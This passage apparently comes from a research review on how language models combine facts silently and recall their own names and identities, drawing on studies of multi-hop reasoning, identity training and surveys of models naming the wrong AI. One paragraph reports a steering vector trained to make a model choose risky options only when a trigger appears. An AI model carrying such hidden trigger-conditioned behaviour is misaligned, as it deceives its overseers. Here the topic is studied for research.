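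*SUIT* (2025) introduces an editing method and compares it with two others on 100 edits from this benchmark. All three methods had accuracy between 26% and 50% when the edited fact came first, and zero when it came last.

A new description of a chatbot would be in that last position, because the model has to reach it through the name. But the zero probably exaggerates the difficulty. OLMo learned its facts through ordinary fine-tuning and did combine them in this order. The test itself may also be part of the reason three different methods all scored exactly zero.

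*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) offers some independent support for the idea that a fact's position matters. It found some evidence that models learn silent two-step reasoning by memorising every relevant fact twice. If models need a separate copy of a fact for each position, a model that has learned only one copy may be unable to use the fact in the other position.

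### Real facts and shortcuts

A released chatbot may have learned most of what it knows about AI companies and products in pretraining, so tests that use two real facts are also relevant. But a model can often answer these tests correctly without combining the facts.

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives this example: which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born? The bridge is 1984, and the answer is the United States. But a model could get this right without using the year. Johansson is American, so her name often appears near "United States" in training text, and the United States also comes up often in writing about the Olympics. A higher score on such questions may therefore only mean that a model has stronger associations.

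Yang and colleagues therefore leave out questions that a model could answer through a shortcut of this kind. They score what remains by latent composability:

$$P(\text{combined answer correct} \mid \text{both single facts known, bridge not written})$$

The condition matters because a model that doesn't know when Johansson was born would fail for a different reason.

Results varied widely by subject even in early tests. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) used 45,595 prompts covering 52 types of combination, and found strong evidence of silent two-step reasoning for at most 23% of the types. Balesni and colleagues found something similar with real facts, using questions such as who founded a particular band's record label. To remove shortcuts, they tried each question without the band's name, and again without the reference to the record label, and dropped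 it if the model got it right either way. Llama 3.1 405B then scored 0% on about half of the question categories when it had to answer immediately, even though it knew the individual facts.

This filter catches answers that a model can guess from part of the question, but not answers it has memorised, for example from an article that names the band, its label and the founder together. Balesni and colleagues suspect that memorisation explains some of the remaining successes.

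Numbers make it easier to find pairs of facts that rarely appear together. One can ask, for example, which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age when he died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, but few texts would have a reason to mention both. On a set of questions built in this way, where always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, newer models did much better than older ones:

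| Model | Two-step questions | Three-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Language models can now do two-step reasoning silently, but not reliably. On four-step questions, all the models tested were at or near chance. Newer releases were not always better, since Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini also depend on an unusual prompt that lists the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers don't hint at the answer, but they let the network do more computation before it replies. Without them, Gemini's score on two-step questions drops from 60% to 46% and Opus 4's from 31% to 17%. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so replies with visible reasoning counted as wrong. Some hidden reasoning may have gone undetected and raised its score a little.

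How well known the facts are may also matter. When the questions were restricted to more prominent facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, although Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. An assistant's own name should be among the more prominent facts it has learned, so these tests may underestimate how easily it can use that name.

Tests by Detkov and colleagues, from October 2026, suggest that models still have this problem. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron made no mistakes on two-step questions when the facts were in the prompt, but answered only 37% to 64% correctly from memory. For chains of four or more facts, they answered at most 12% correctly. The models knew each fact individually. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly links two entities that aren't next to each other, or in which an earlier name gives away a later one. Shortcuts could still have helped, because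 an article about *Jaws* can mention its director's year of birth even if Wikidata has no direct link between the film and the year.

### One fact in the prompt and one in the weights

A system prompt that reads "You are Pangolin" supplies one fact and leaves the model to recall the other. None of the tests so far has this arrangement. Detkov and colleagues include a condition in which models can use both the prompt and their memory, but the prompt contains all the facts under their real names, so the models have every fact in both places. This condition produced the best scores on long chains, 36% to 71% with six facts.

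Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, did split the facts between the prompt and the weights. In their example, the prompt contains the sentence "Z-man was born on earth", and the model has to give the shape of the planet where Z-man was born. They had already checked that the model knew the Earth's shape. The prompt connects Z-man to the Earth just as a system prompt connects the model to Pangolin, and in both cases the model has to recall the other fact.

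The questions were multiple choice, with "unknown" as an option. These are the shares of "unknown" answers on questions about biology:

| Model | Neither fact in the prompt | One fact in the prompt | Both facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 66% | 46% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 60% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46% | 76% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 63% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 59% | 13% |
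| Qwen 2 7B | 40% | 81% | 29% |

Five of the six models chose "unknown" more often with one fact in the prompt than with neither, even though the prompt now contained the fact they were missing. Most were also less accurate. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models tend to rely on the prompt and suppress what they learned in training. The instructions had told the models to combine the information with their own knowledge. When the instructions added that the information was insufficient, GPT-4o's share of "unknown" answers fell from 60% to 27%.

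This counts against the idea that moving a fact into the prompt always makes the task easier. A model could treat its system prompt as complete and not recall anything else about Pangolin. However, the biology questions were about artificial organisms, and a model might reasonably not apply ordinary biology to them. "You are Pangolin" also looks less like a passage to answer questions from. The models trained on documents about PRISM-4 acted on what they had learned when the system prompt gave them that name, so a name in the prompt doesn't generally stop a model from using what it learned about that name.

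Cheng and colleagues also let the models write out their reasoning, so their experiments don't measure silent combination. The models could have written "Z-man was born on Earth, and the Earth is spherical", but they often didn't recall the missing fact.

Cohen and colleagues come closer to comparing the two locations. They edited new facts into the weights and, separately, put them in the prompt while the model's other knowledge stayed in its weights. The prompt gave the best overall scores on their benchmark. If this holds for names, "You are Pangolin" should work better in the prompt than edited into the weights. But the overall score combines six tests, some of which check whether other facts about the same person survive the edit. Many of the new facts were also deliberately false, so the model had to override something it had learned. Direct editing is also a poor substitute for post-training.

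In the opposite split, the identity is in the weights and the description is in the prompt, as when an assistant reads a search result about itself. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) tested a similar arrangement by removing the passage with the first fact from the prompt when the model already knew that fact. Accuracy on two-step questions fell in most settings, so recalling the fact worked less well than reading it. But accuracy generally rose on questions with more steps, which makes it hard to draw a general rule.

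None of these experiments changes only whether the first fact is in the prompt or the weights while also preventing the model from writing out its reasoning. That putting one fact in the prompt helps with silent reasoning about ordinary facts is therefore inferred, not tested directly. Models are good at recalling single facts and easily combine two facts in a prompt, but they often fail to combine two facts from memory. Putting one of them in the prompt leaves only one to recall, which should help. This assumes that a model can use a name in its prompt to recall a description about as easily as it can answer a direct question about that name, and the Z-man results are a reason to be careful about that assumption.

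### How a model's own name differs from Russ's spouse

All of these questions contain a cue, such as the name Russ, whereas a question about the weather gives a model no cue to recall its own name. This difference alone could make scores on questions about spouses and elements overstate how well a chatbot would use learned descriptions of itself.

They could also underestimate a model's ability to combine two facts if post-training has made its name much more familiar than the facts about Russ. Developers add the name after pretraining, as Balesni and colleagues did with Russ's marriage, but it may end up as familiar as a fact from pretraining. We can't tell from the experiments whether such a name would behave like an invented fact or a natural one, because familiarity is only one possible reason why natural facts combine more easily.

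Llama had also learned a lot about Scala before anyone connected it with Nadia. A new chatbot's name may hardly appear in its pretraining text, because most writing about a chatbot comes after its release. Where the name does appear, the text may describe an earlier model in the same series. The new model could then combine its name with that description perfectly and still act on information about its predecessor.

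## Why would a name in the prompt make the second step easier?

A name in the prompt probably helps because the model's earliest layers can start looking up the description. If the name is only in the weights, the model has to produce it first. By then there may be too few layers left to look up the description, or the name may be in a form that those layers can't use. Researchers have found evidence for both problems with ordinary facts about people, songs and cities. They didn't trace a chatbot's own name through a network, so applying their results to Pangolin is an inference.

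### How text passes through a model

Almost all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, the activations at each token's position start as a list of numbers that represents only that token. They then pass through a stack of layers, always in the same order. Many of the smaller models that researchers study have 32 layers.

Each layer updates the activations in two ways. Attention copies information from earlier positions, so the position of "she" can receive information about the woman whose name came before it. Then a component called an MLP works on each position separately and can add facts associated with what is already there. At the position of "Eiffel Tower", for example, an MLP might add information about Paris. If $h_\ell$ stands for the activations at one position after layer $\ell$, then

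$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Much of the factual lookup happens in the early and middle layers, while the last layers mostly determine the next token. The model selects that token using the activations at the final position, adds it to the text, and runs through the layers again to select another.

Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If a result first appears at layer 20, layer 10 can't use it, even when the model processes later tokens, because attention in each layer reads only what the layer before it produced. The result can get back to layer 1 only if the model outputs it as a token.

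### The weather question in a 32-layer model

The table shows how a model that has read about Pangolin processes the question about the weather across its layers. The layer numbers are illustrative, not measurements.

| Layers | "You are Pangolin" is in the prompt | The name is only in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The name's position already contains "Pangolin" | No position contains the name |
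| 5–12 | MLPs at that position add facts about Pangolin, including that it answers in German | The position where the reply will start collects signs that the assistant is about to speak |
| 13–18 | Attention copies the information about German to the position where the reply will start | MLPs turn those signs into a representation of "Pangolin" |
| 19–26 | "Es" becomes more likely than "It" as the first word | MLPs have to use that representation to look up German |
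| 27–32 | The model settles on "Es" | The information about German has to change the first word from "It" to "Es" in the few layers that remain |

With the name in the prompt, the lookup doesn't depend on the user's question. The system prompt comes first and attention only copies from earlier positions, so the activations at the name's position are the same whether the user asks about the weather or cooking. The model can still fail if attention doesn't copy the information about German to where the reply starts.

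Without the name in the prompt, the two lookups have to happen one after the other, but post-training might make the first very short. Chat software usually places a marker before each of the assistant's replies, and this marker appears in every post-training dialogue. The model could learn to associate the marker itself with Pangolin, so that an MLP adds the name within the first few layers. A trained name would then be available almost as early as one in the prompt.

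If the model writes "I am Pangolin" in a chain of thought, the name becomes an input token, which the model processes from layer 1. The rest of the process can then follow the middle column of the table.

### Running out of layers

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (*Hopping Too Late*, 2024) measured when each step happens for prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They copied the activations from one position and layer into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe whatever those activations represent. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, the activations probably encoded him.

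In prompts that Llama 3 8B completed correctly, the bridge first became readable at the end of "Imagine", at layer 9 of the model's 32 layers on average. The final answer became readable at the end of the prompt, around layer 14. When the model could recall each fact but failed to combine them, the bridge appeared around layer 12, and the answer, if it appeared at all, around layer 17. Biran and colleagues suggest that the bridge sometimes appears too late, after the layers that contain the fact required for the next step.

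To test this, they copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. This gave the model a second chance to use the early layers, and it produced the correct answer in 32% to 66% of the failed cases, depending on the model and on which position they copied. The knowledge was therefore often in the network but out of reach. These percentages are a best case, however, because a prompt counted as a success if any combination of layers worked. In a 32-layer model there can be

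$$\frac{32 \times 31}{2} = 496$$

combinations, and nobody would know in advance which one to choose.

The measured timing supports the explanation less clearly. In two of the six models, the bridge appeared slightly earlier in failed cases than in successful ones. It was readable in 41% to 78% of failed cases, so models often completed the first step and still got the answer wrong. A late bridge probably explains some failures, but a model may also have the bridge in time and be unable to use it.

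The steps don't always follow a strict order either. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of measurement on questions that combine up to four facts. They found the expected order with two facts, but with four, Llama 3 8B's final answer was readable at the end of the question around layer 4, before the first bridge became readable around layer 6. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers pick out the relevant ones. This recall probably works best when the question contains words associated with the answer, which the question about the weather doesn't.

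If a model has to find its name before it can look up the description, the description must be stored in later layers than the name. Balesni and colleagues tried to create this order in Llama 3 8B using their invented facts about couples. They taught the model who was married to whom by changing only layers 0 to 12, and where the spouses were born by changing only layers 12 to 24. They then trained all the layers on questions that combined the two facts, and ran the whole sequence twice to limit forgetting. The loss improved slightly but stayed close to chance.

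The model's accuracy already gave reason to doubt that order was the whole problem. If the facts had appeared in random order during training, about half of the pairs would have been in the right order, and the model should have answered about half of the combined questions correctly, but its accuracy was at chance level.

Balesni and colleagues also tried to make the model find the bridge. They added a training signal at layer 10 that pushed the activations at the end of "Russ's spouse" towards a representation of Hay. The model learned to do this for the couples in its combined training questions but not for the others. Because it still didn't find the bridge in the test questions, we can't tell from this experiment whether finding the bridge would have been enough.

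### A name that the model can write but not look up

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the problem is how the network represents the bridge, the name that links the two facts. Learning that Russ is married to Hay trains a model to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning that Hay was born in Showing trains it to use "Hay" as an input. This training doesn't require the activations that lead the model to write "Hay" to resemble the ones it has after reading "Hay". So if the model doesn't write out "Hay" first, its later layers may not be able to use the activations from the first step to find Hay's birthplace.

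A chatbot's training could easily have the same gap. Dialogues in which the assistant introduces itself train it to output "Pangolin", while articles about Pangolin train it to predict the text that comes after the name. A system prompt avoids the problem by putting the name in the input, as the articles did.

This was speculation when Balesni and colleagues proposed it, but experiments on small models have since supported it. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained small transformers on invented facts of the form "a leads to b" and "b leads to c". They took the activations from which a model was about to output b and inserted them where it would normally take b as input. The model never output c for pairs of facts it had not been trained to combine.

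They then added training examples that paired each b with itself. In the simplest version of the task, several kinds of transformer now answered nearly all the two-step questions, though they had seen none in training. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of relations for each a rose from one to nine.

But the models may not have been reasoning in two steps. Lin and colleagues analysed a simplified one-layer network and found that the added examples caused training to link a directly to c. A chatbot with such a link could answer in German without retrieving "Pangolin".

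*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves for a similarly simplified model that the added examples are necessary. Without them, the model's representations of a and b stay almost unrelated, and it can't answer the combined questions even though it has learned both facts. This result doesn't transfer directly to large language models, because they learn to copy and restate names during pretraining, which Lin and colleagues regard as a natural version of pairing b with itself. But Llama 3 8B could presumably repeat the name "Hay" and still failed with two invented facts, so being able to copy a name isn't enough.

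Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer on a large set of invented facts and on two-step questions that used only some of them. After long training, the model could answer new two-step questions, but only if the second fact had already been used as the second step of another question, while the first fact didn't need to have been used as a first step before.

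They found that the lower layers produced the bridge correctly. Near the end of training, when they replaced the bridge's activations at layer 5 with activations for the same item taken from a different fact, the model still gave the right answer. The failure came from the upper layers. When a model answers a single-step question, the lower layers already find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output, so the upper layers never learn to look up a fact starting from a bridge.

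Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by giving the upper layers extra training on the missing facts, presented as activations instead of tokens. The model then did substantially better on the questions it had failed, although the training contained no two-step questions. Running the activations through the same layers twice also worked, because it returned the bridge to earlier layers that could use it.

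If large models work the same way, repeating Pangolin's name thousands of times in post-training would strengthen only the first step, producing the name. Documents that always refer to Pangolin by name might teach the model to recall facts about Pangolin only when it starts from the written name. Putting "You are Pangolin" in the prompt provides that starting point.

### Separate copies of the same fact

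A person who knows who everyone's boss is can use that knowledge anywhere in a chain of reasoning. A transformer may need to store it once for each place. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* explains this with the question "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" If $f$ looks up a person's relationships, the efficient method is to use it twice:

$$f(f(\text{Bob}, \text{mother}), \text{boss})$$

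But the model passes through each layer only once per token. If $f$ is in the early layers, the model can't use it after finding Bob's mother. It needs a second function, $f_2$, which stores the same facts in later layers.

Storing everything twice takes up more of the network, and this makes the idea testable. The experiments used invented people with 17 relationships each. For 1,000 people, one copy of these relationships takes about

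$$1{,}000 \times 17 \times \log_2 1{,}000 \approx 169{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

and two copies take about 339,000. Earlier research had found that transformers can memorise up to about 2 bits per parameter. By comparing models of different sizes, one can estimate how many copies they need. The results fitted two copies best when the models answered immediately, and one copy when they wrote out the intermediate step.

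A separate test supported the same conclusion. Every fact appeared in single-step questions, but the models could use a fact in a given position in a two-step question only if it had appeared in that position in training. However, the models had at most 15 million parameters and stored about 1.6 bits per parameter in the single-step tests, not 2. The bridge was also no easier to read from the activations of models that combined facts than from those of models that had memorised the answers.

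Feng and colleagues found something similar in the much larger OLMo-7B. Fine-tuning stored each new fact in many layers, and different layers were useful for different questions. They showed this by freezing some layers (preventing training from changing them). The table gives the correct answer's average rank, where 0 is best and random ordering would give 9.5.

| Frozen layers | New fact comes first, as in "John Doe lives in Tokyo" | New fact comes last, as in "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" |
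|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |

In all three cases the model recalled the new facts perfectly when asked about them directly. Either set of layers was therefore enough for direct recall, but the model needed the last eight layers to use a new fact at the end of a chain.

This suggests why a name in the prompt would help. When a model has to supply its own name, a newly learned description comes at the end of the chain, so the model depends on whatever copy is in the last layers. When the name is in the prompt, the model can probably use either copy, as it does for a direct question. Freezing the first 24 layers improved the results for facts at the end of a chain. A developer who wants an assistant to act on new documents about itself might therefore do better by training only the last layers, though Feng and colleagues didn't test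 this with a model's own name.

Balesni and colleagues put their couples' birthplaces in layers 12 to 24, below the eight layers that mattered most in OLMo. They may have chosen the wrong layers, but the location of the facts is unlikely to be the full explanation, because their ordinary fine-tuning changed every layer, including the last eight, and also failed.

A stored fact is also useless unless other parts of the network can retrieve it and work out what follows. Feng and colleagues argue that the pathways for doing this form during pretraining, when a model that has already learned a fact is trained on one of its consequences. The model can either memorize the consequence or learn to derive it from the fact. If it learns to derive it, it can use the same pathway for facts it learns later.

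The experiment used nonsense words. Each city was paired with an animal. Tokyo's was the tiger, so "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". Models that learned the "dax" facts before the "wug" consequences, or learned them mixed together, could later infer a new person's animal from their city. Models that learned the consequences first were much worse at this, although they had memorised the same sentences.

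In another test, Feng and colleagues took the weight change from the stage when one model learned the consequences and added it to another model that had learned different "dax" facts. The average number of wrong animals ranked above the right one fell from 9.13 to 1.13. It fell only to 8.38 when the change came from a model that had learned only the consequences. The transferred weight change must therefore have contained a general way of using "dax" facts, as well as some memorised answers.

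Pretraining gives a model plenty of practice in linking a person to a city and the city to a language. It also includes plays, novels and interviews in which a named character has certain traits and speaks accordingly, which should help a model that reads "You are Pangolin". It is less clear where a model would learn to get from "the assistant replying now" to a name and then to a trait without writing out the steps. Transcripts of chatbot conversations might provide some practice, but they often mention the name or show the behaviour directly.

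A chatbot that always gives its name correctly might still be unable to use it to infer anything else. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which support further inferences, from inert facts, which a model can only recall. How well the model recalled facts was a worse guide to whether they would be active than how easily a simple linear formula could read them from the activations before fine-tuning.

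### With both facts in the prompt

When the prompt contains both facts, the model only has to connect them. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, worked out how a three-layer transformer does this. They gave it prompts containing five chains, each with a link from a to b and another from b to c, and asked for the end of one chain.

In the trained model, the first layer copied each item to the later item it was linked to. The second layer used a to find b, and the third used b to find c. These steps relied almost entirely on attention. Removing the MLPs, which would do the factual lookup in a larger model, made almost no difference. The model still needed successive layers, but the bridge, b, appeared twice in the text, so the model only had to match the two occurrences.

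Before the small model learned this solution, it guessed for a while among the ends of the five chains. Llama 2 7B behaved similarly, and adding one irrelevant chain halved the probability it gave to the right answer. Fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts, each with one irrelevant chain, largely solved the problem, even for prompts with four irrelevant chains. A weak model might likewise answer in the wrong manner if its system prompt described both Aardvark and Pangolin.

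Having the facts in the prompt doesn't guarantee success even in a much larger model. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. Each prompt gave three people's birth years and said which of three other people was born in the same year as each. When asked for the birth year of someone in the second group, most models' accuracy stayed close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. Leading open-weight models have answered other two-step questions from the prompt without mistakes, so models can learn to combine facts this way, but apparently only after a great deal of training. A name in the prompt makes the task easier for a model with this ability but may help other models very little.

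### Changing the behaviour without using the name

Training an identity into a model might change how it behaves in general, so that it doesn't need to look up its name. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a simple way for this to happen in Google's Gemma 3 12B. In one task, they fine-tuned the model to always choose the risky option in a range of situations. The training examples never labelled the choices as risky, but the model could afterwards identify itself as a risk-taker.

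They used a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. That addition could have had a different effect on every text. To see what it did, Wang and colleagues compared its output at 20 positions in a training example with its output at 20 positions in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In almost every case, the changes lay along the same line. Training had done something close to adding one constant list of numbers, $v$, to the activations:

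$$h' = h + v$$

Wang and colleagues then left out LoRA and trained only $v$, which they call a steering vector. This worked at least as well on the tasks where LoRA succeeded. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) also used a single steering vector to recover behaviour that a model had learned through fine-tuning.

If training on documents about Pangolin added a constant push towards German, the model would answer in German without retrieving its identity. Late bridges and missing copies would then not matter.

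It isn't clear that descriptions have this effect. Wang and colleagues mention the Pangolin experiment but didn't repeat it, and the training examples in their risk task demonstrated the behaviour rather than describing it. The original experiment taught the models about several chatbots with incompatible tasks, so a push towards German on every prompt would help with Pangolin but hurt with the others. A constant change is more plausible when a developer trains one assistant on many documents about its own behaviour and nothing in the training contradicts them.

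In two other tasks, the name did matter. In one, Gemma learned facts about a city known only as "City 12345" and then had to identify the real city. Here, the steering vectors that Wang and colleagues trained acted only at the tokens of the codename. This is much closer to what would happen with "You are Pangolin" in the prompt, where the name's position can supply the information.

Running the same model under another name, as one could with PRISM-4, wouldn't always reveal which mechanism it is using. Wang and colleagues also trained a steering vector to produce risky choices only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Although they added the same vector every time, the model made risky choices with the trigger and safe ones without it. Their preliminary evidence suggests that the vector changed what information attention took from the trigger. A name could act as such a trigger, so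 a model that speaks German only when the prompt contains "Pangolin" hasn't necessarily looked up a description of Pangolin.

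## How reliably does a model know its name and developer without being told?

Models asked who they are usually don't give a wrong name. In August 2026, researchers asked 190 models questions such as "Who are you?" without a system prompt, and about 8% of the answers contained the wrong name. But to act on a learned description of itself, a model must use its name when the user has asked about something else, and there is much less evidence that models can do this.

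### How a name gets into the weights

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, is one of the few developers that publish the examples they use to teach a model its name. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes how Ai2 turned Meta's Llama 3.1 into an assistant called Tülu 3. The team wrote answers by hand for 24 prompts and repeated each prompt ten times, making 240 of the 939,344 fine-tuning examples, or about one in 3,900. Most of the 240 appear to be about identity, since *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counts 220 identity examples. Fine-tuning went through the data twice, so Tülu 3 was trained on examples about its identity fewer than 500 times.

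*Olmo 3* (2025) reports even smaller proportions for a later family of Ai2 models. The fine-tuning data for the Think version, which writes out its reasoning, included 290 identity prompts among about 2.27 million examples. The Instruct version, which answers without writing out its reasoning first, started from the fine-tuned Think model, and its data included another 69 hardcoded examples among 2.15 million. Other developers may use far more, but a model that has been trained to know its name hasn't necessarily seen thousands of repetitions of it.

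A few hundred examples can also teach a model something broader than its developer intended. Murray and colleagues found that Tülu 3 sometimes produces the claim that Ai2 made other companies' models. Of the 1,000 answers in the training data most similar to this claim, 212 were paired with a question about an AI model's creator, nearly as many as there are identity examples in total. Tülu 3 seems to have learned to answer "Ai2" when asked who made an AI. Its training text probably also named the real makers, since the text used to train its base model, Llama 3.1, runs to December 2023, nine months after Anthropic announced Claude.

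A model with this habit answers "Who made you?" correctly without connecting itself to anything, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it can make the identity hop.

The name a model is trained to use also competes with names from pretraining. Olmo 3's pretraining text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek only 65,831 times. Before any post-training, 25.6% of Olmo 3 32B's answers to identity questions already identified it as GPT, and about another 10% identified it as Claude, DeepSeek or Gemini. The assistants that introduce themselves in its training text are probably ChatGPT more often than any other. Developers may be able to use pretraining to teach a model its own name instead. Two base models from the Qwen 3.5 family often identify themselves as Qwen, which suggests that their developer, Alibaba, included text about Qwen's identity in pretraining.

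### Learning a name from another model's answers

A model can pick up another model's identity from training on answers that never mention it. Researchers fine-tuned the Olmo 3 32B base model on 1,000 everyday questions with answers written either by people or by another AI, after removing every example that named a model or an AI company.

Olmo claimed to be GPT 25.6% of the time before training, 45.5% after training on answers written by people, and 70.5% after training on GPT-4o's answers to the same questions. The first increase was partly because the model gave some AI's name more often after training. The 25-point difference between the two trained versions must come from who wrote the answers. Claude Sonnet 4's answers had an even larger effect, with Olmo claiming to be Claude 52.8% of the time after training on them, compared with 2.8% after training on answers written by people.

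Writing style is the likely explanation. Olmo's pretraining text contains many samples of ChatGPT's and Claude's writing, often labelled with the model's name, so a model that learns to write like Claude may also give Claude's name as its own. This resembles GPT-4o's step from replies in German to the name Pangolin, except that here the clue is the model's own style.

Two further results support this explanation. When the researchers had Sonnet 4's answers rewritten in crude "caveman" English, the effect nearly disappeared in two of the three models tested. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, it fell from 66 to 28 percentage points, so that model must have responded to the content as well. The effect also tended to be larger in base models with more recent training text, which contains more writing by AI. Answers from GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had little effect on Olmo, perhaps because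 their styles were less common in its training text.

Each of these results comes from a single training run and 176 answers, so small differences between models may be noise. The effects of GPT-4o's and Claude's answers on Olmo are too large to dismiss as noise.

Removing other companies' names from the training data therefore doesn't fully protect a model's identity. Ai2 did this for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, but it still trained Olmo 3 Instruct on many answers from GPT-4.1, which may help explain why Olmo's Instruct models often call themselves ChatGPT. Thorough identity training seems to offer more protection. When the researchers repeated the experiment on models that had already been through post-training, the effect varied widely, and Nvidia's Nemotron models hardly changed.

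### What models answer when someone asks

In the August 2026 survey, researchers asked each model eight short questions in eight languages, five times per language, for a total of 320 answers per model. Many services that host models add a hidden system prompt, which could give the model its name or a false one. To detect these prompts, the researchers sent a very short message such as "hi" and checked how many tokens the service counted. They excluded any service that counted too many for such a short message.

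About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once. That sounds worse than it is, because 320 answers provide many chances for a rare mistake. If a model gives a wrong name with probability $r$ each time, then

$$P(\text{at least one wrong name}) = 1 - (1 - r)^{320}$$

and even an error rate of 0.3% makes this about 62%. The median model gave a wrong name in under 1% of its answers. Since the average was 8%, the half of the models with the most mistakes must account for over 90% of all the wrong names.

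The survey counted an answer as wrong only if it contained another AI's name. A reply such as "I'm an AI assistant" wasn't counted as wrong, even though it didn't show that the model knew its name. So at most 92% of answers gave the right name.

Whether a model gives its correct name can depend on the language of the question. Wrong names were least common in English and most common in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, while Qwen 2.5 models never did so in Chinese but often did in Korean, Russian and Spanish. A model may have learned that an assistant writing in Chinese is probably DeepSeek or Qwen, and this expectation can outweigh an identity learned mostly from English examples. Identity in the weights therefore isn't a fixed property of a model, since the same weights can produce the right name in one conversation and a wrong one in another.

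Opus 4.8 gave wrong names significantly more often through Google's cloud platform than through Anthropic's own service, though neither added a detectable system prompt.

Leading questions caused further mistakes. Models from other families answered yes to "Are you Qwen?" more often than to the same question about any other name. Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek came next, and almost no models wrongly answered yes for Mistral or Llama.

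Earlier surveys found lower rates. In March 2026, 38 of 102 models claimed to be a different AI at least once. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found "identity confusion" in 7 of 27 models. These lower rates don't show that models are getting worse, because the March survey collected only 56 answers per model, mostly in English and Chinese, and so was less likely to catch a rare mistake.

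Li and colleagues also tested whether the confused models were copies of the models they claimed to be. They found clear differences between the models' outputs and concluded that the false claims were hallucinations. These differences are good evidence that a company didn't simply rename someone else's model, but weaker evidence that it didn't train on that model's answers. A thousand answers were enough to change what Olmo called itself, but are unlikely to have made it write just like GPT-4o otherwise.

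### When the name is wrong

Some models that get their name wrong nearly always give the same wrong name. Moonshot's Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 often gave a wrong name in the August survey, and when they did, it was Claude 95% to 100% of the time. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs on a large scale, which would explain the pattern. But the Olmo experiment shows that a model's claim to be Claude is poor proof of such training by itself, because pretraining and a slight change in style can also produce it.

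Other models give many different wrong names. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers. It used more than a dozen wrong names, and the most common accounted for less than half of its mistakes.

The difference affects the description hop. If Kimi takes itself to be Claude and then uses what it has read about Claude, both hops would work, but its behavior could consistently match descriptions of the wrong AI. A model that gives varying names for itself is more likely to behave inconsistently or to use no description at all.

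Li and colleagues report that Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to identify OpenAI as its developer and, when a user asked for details of its programming interface, gave a link to OpenAI's site for developers. Spark may have misidentified its developer and then used that mistake to find the link. But links to OpenAI's documentation are so common in training text that it could have produced one without using any information about its own identity. iFlytek attributed the problem to overlapping training data and has since fixed it.

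DeepSeek V3 claimed to be ChatGPT and wrote in its reasoning, "As ChatGPT, I should respond accordingly." The wrong name was then in its context, where it could cause the model to draw on what it had learned about ChatGPT.

A model that claims to be another model doesn't necessarily behave like it. After training on Sonnet 4's answers, a large Qwen 3.5 model claimed to be Claude 40.3% of the time. But on 20 questions about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, its answers still followed the Chinese government's position far more often than Sonnet 4's did. For example, it called Taiwan an inalienable part of China all five times it was asked, while Sonnet 4 hedged each time. This is only a weak test of the description hop, because Qwen may never have read a description of how Claude discusses Taiwan, and its own post-training had probably taught it what to say.

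A model that gets its family name right can still apply its predecessor's description to itself. The fine-tuned models mostly named older and better-known members of a family. One that had learned from Sonnet 4 introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Using the name when nobody asks

GPT-4o provides a rare comparison between a model that has its name in the prompt and the same model without it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* gave it a list of good and bad words, such as "wonderful" and "terrible", and asked it to put one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini", after each one. Nobody asked GPT-4o who it was. In the results, 1 means that it always favoured GPT and 0.5 means no preference:

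| How GPT-4o was used | GPT or Claude | GPT or Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| On the ChatGPT website | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Through the programming interface, with no system prompt | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Through the same interface, with one line giving its name | 0.91 | 0.94 |

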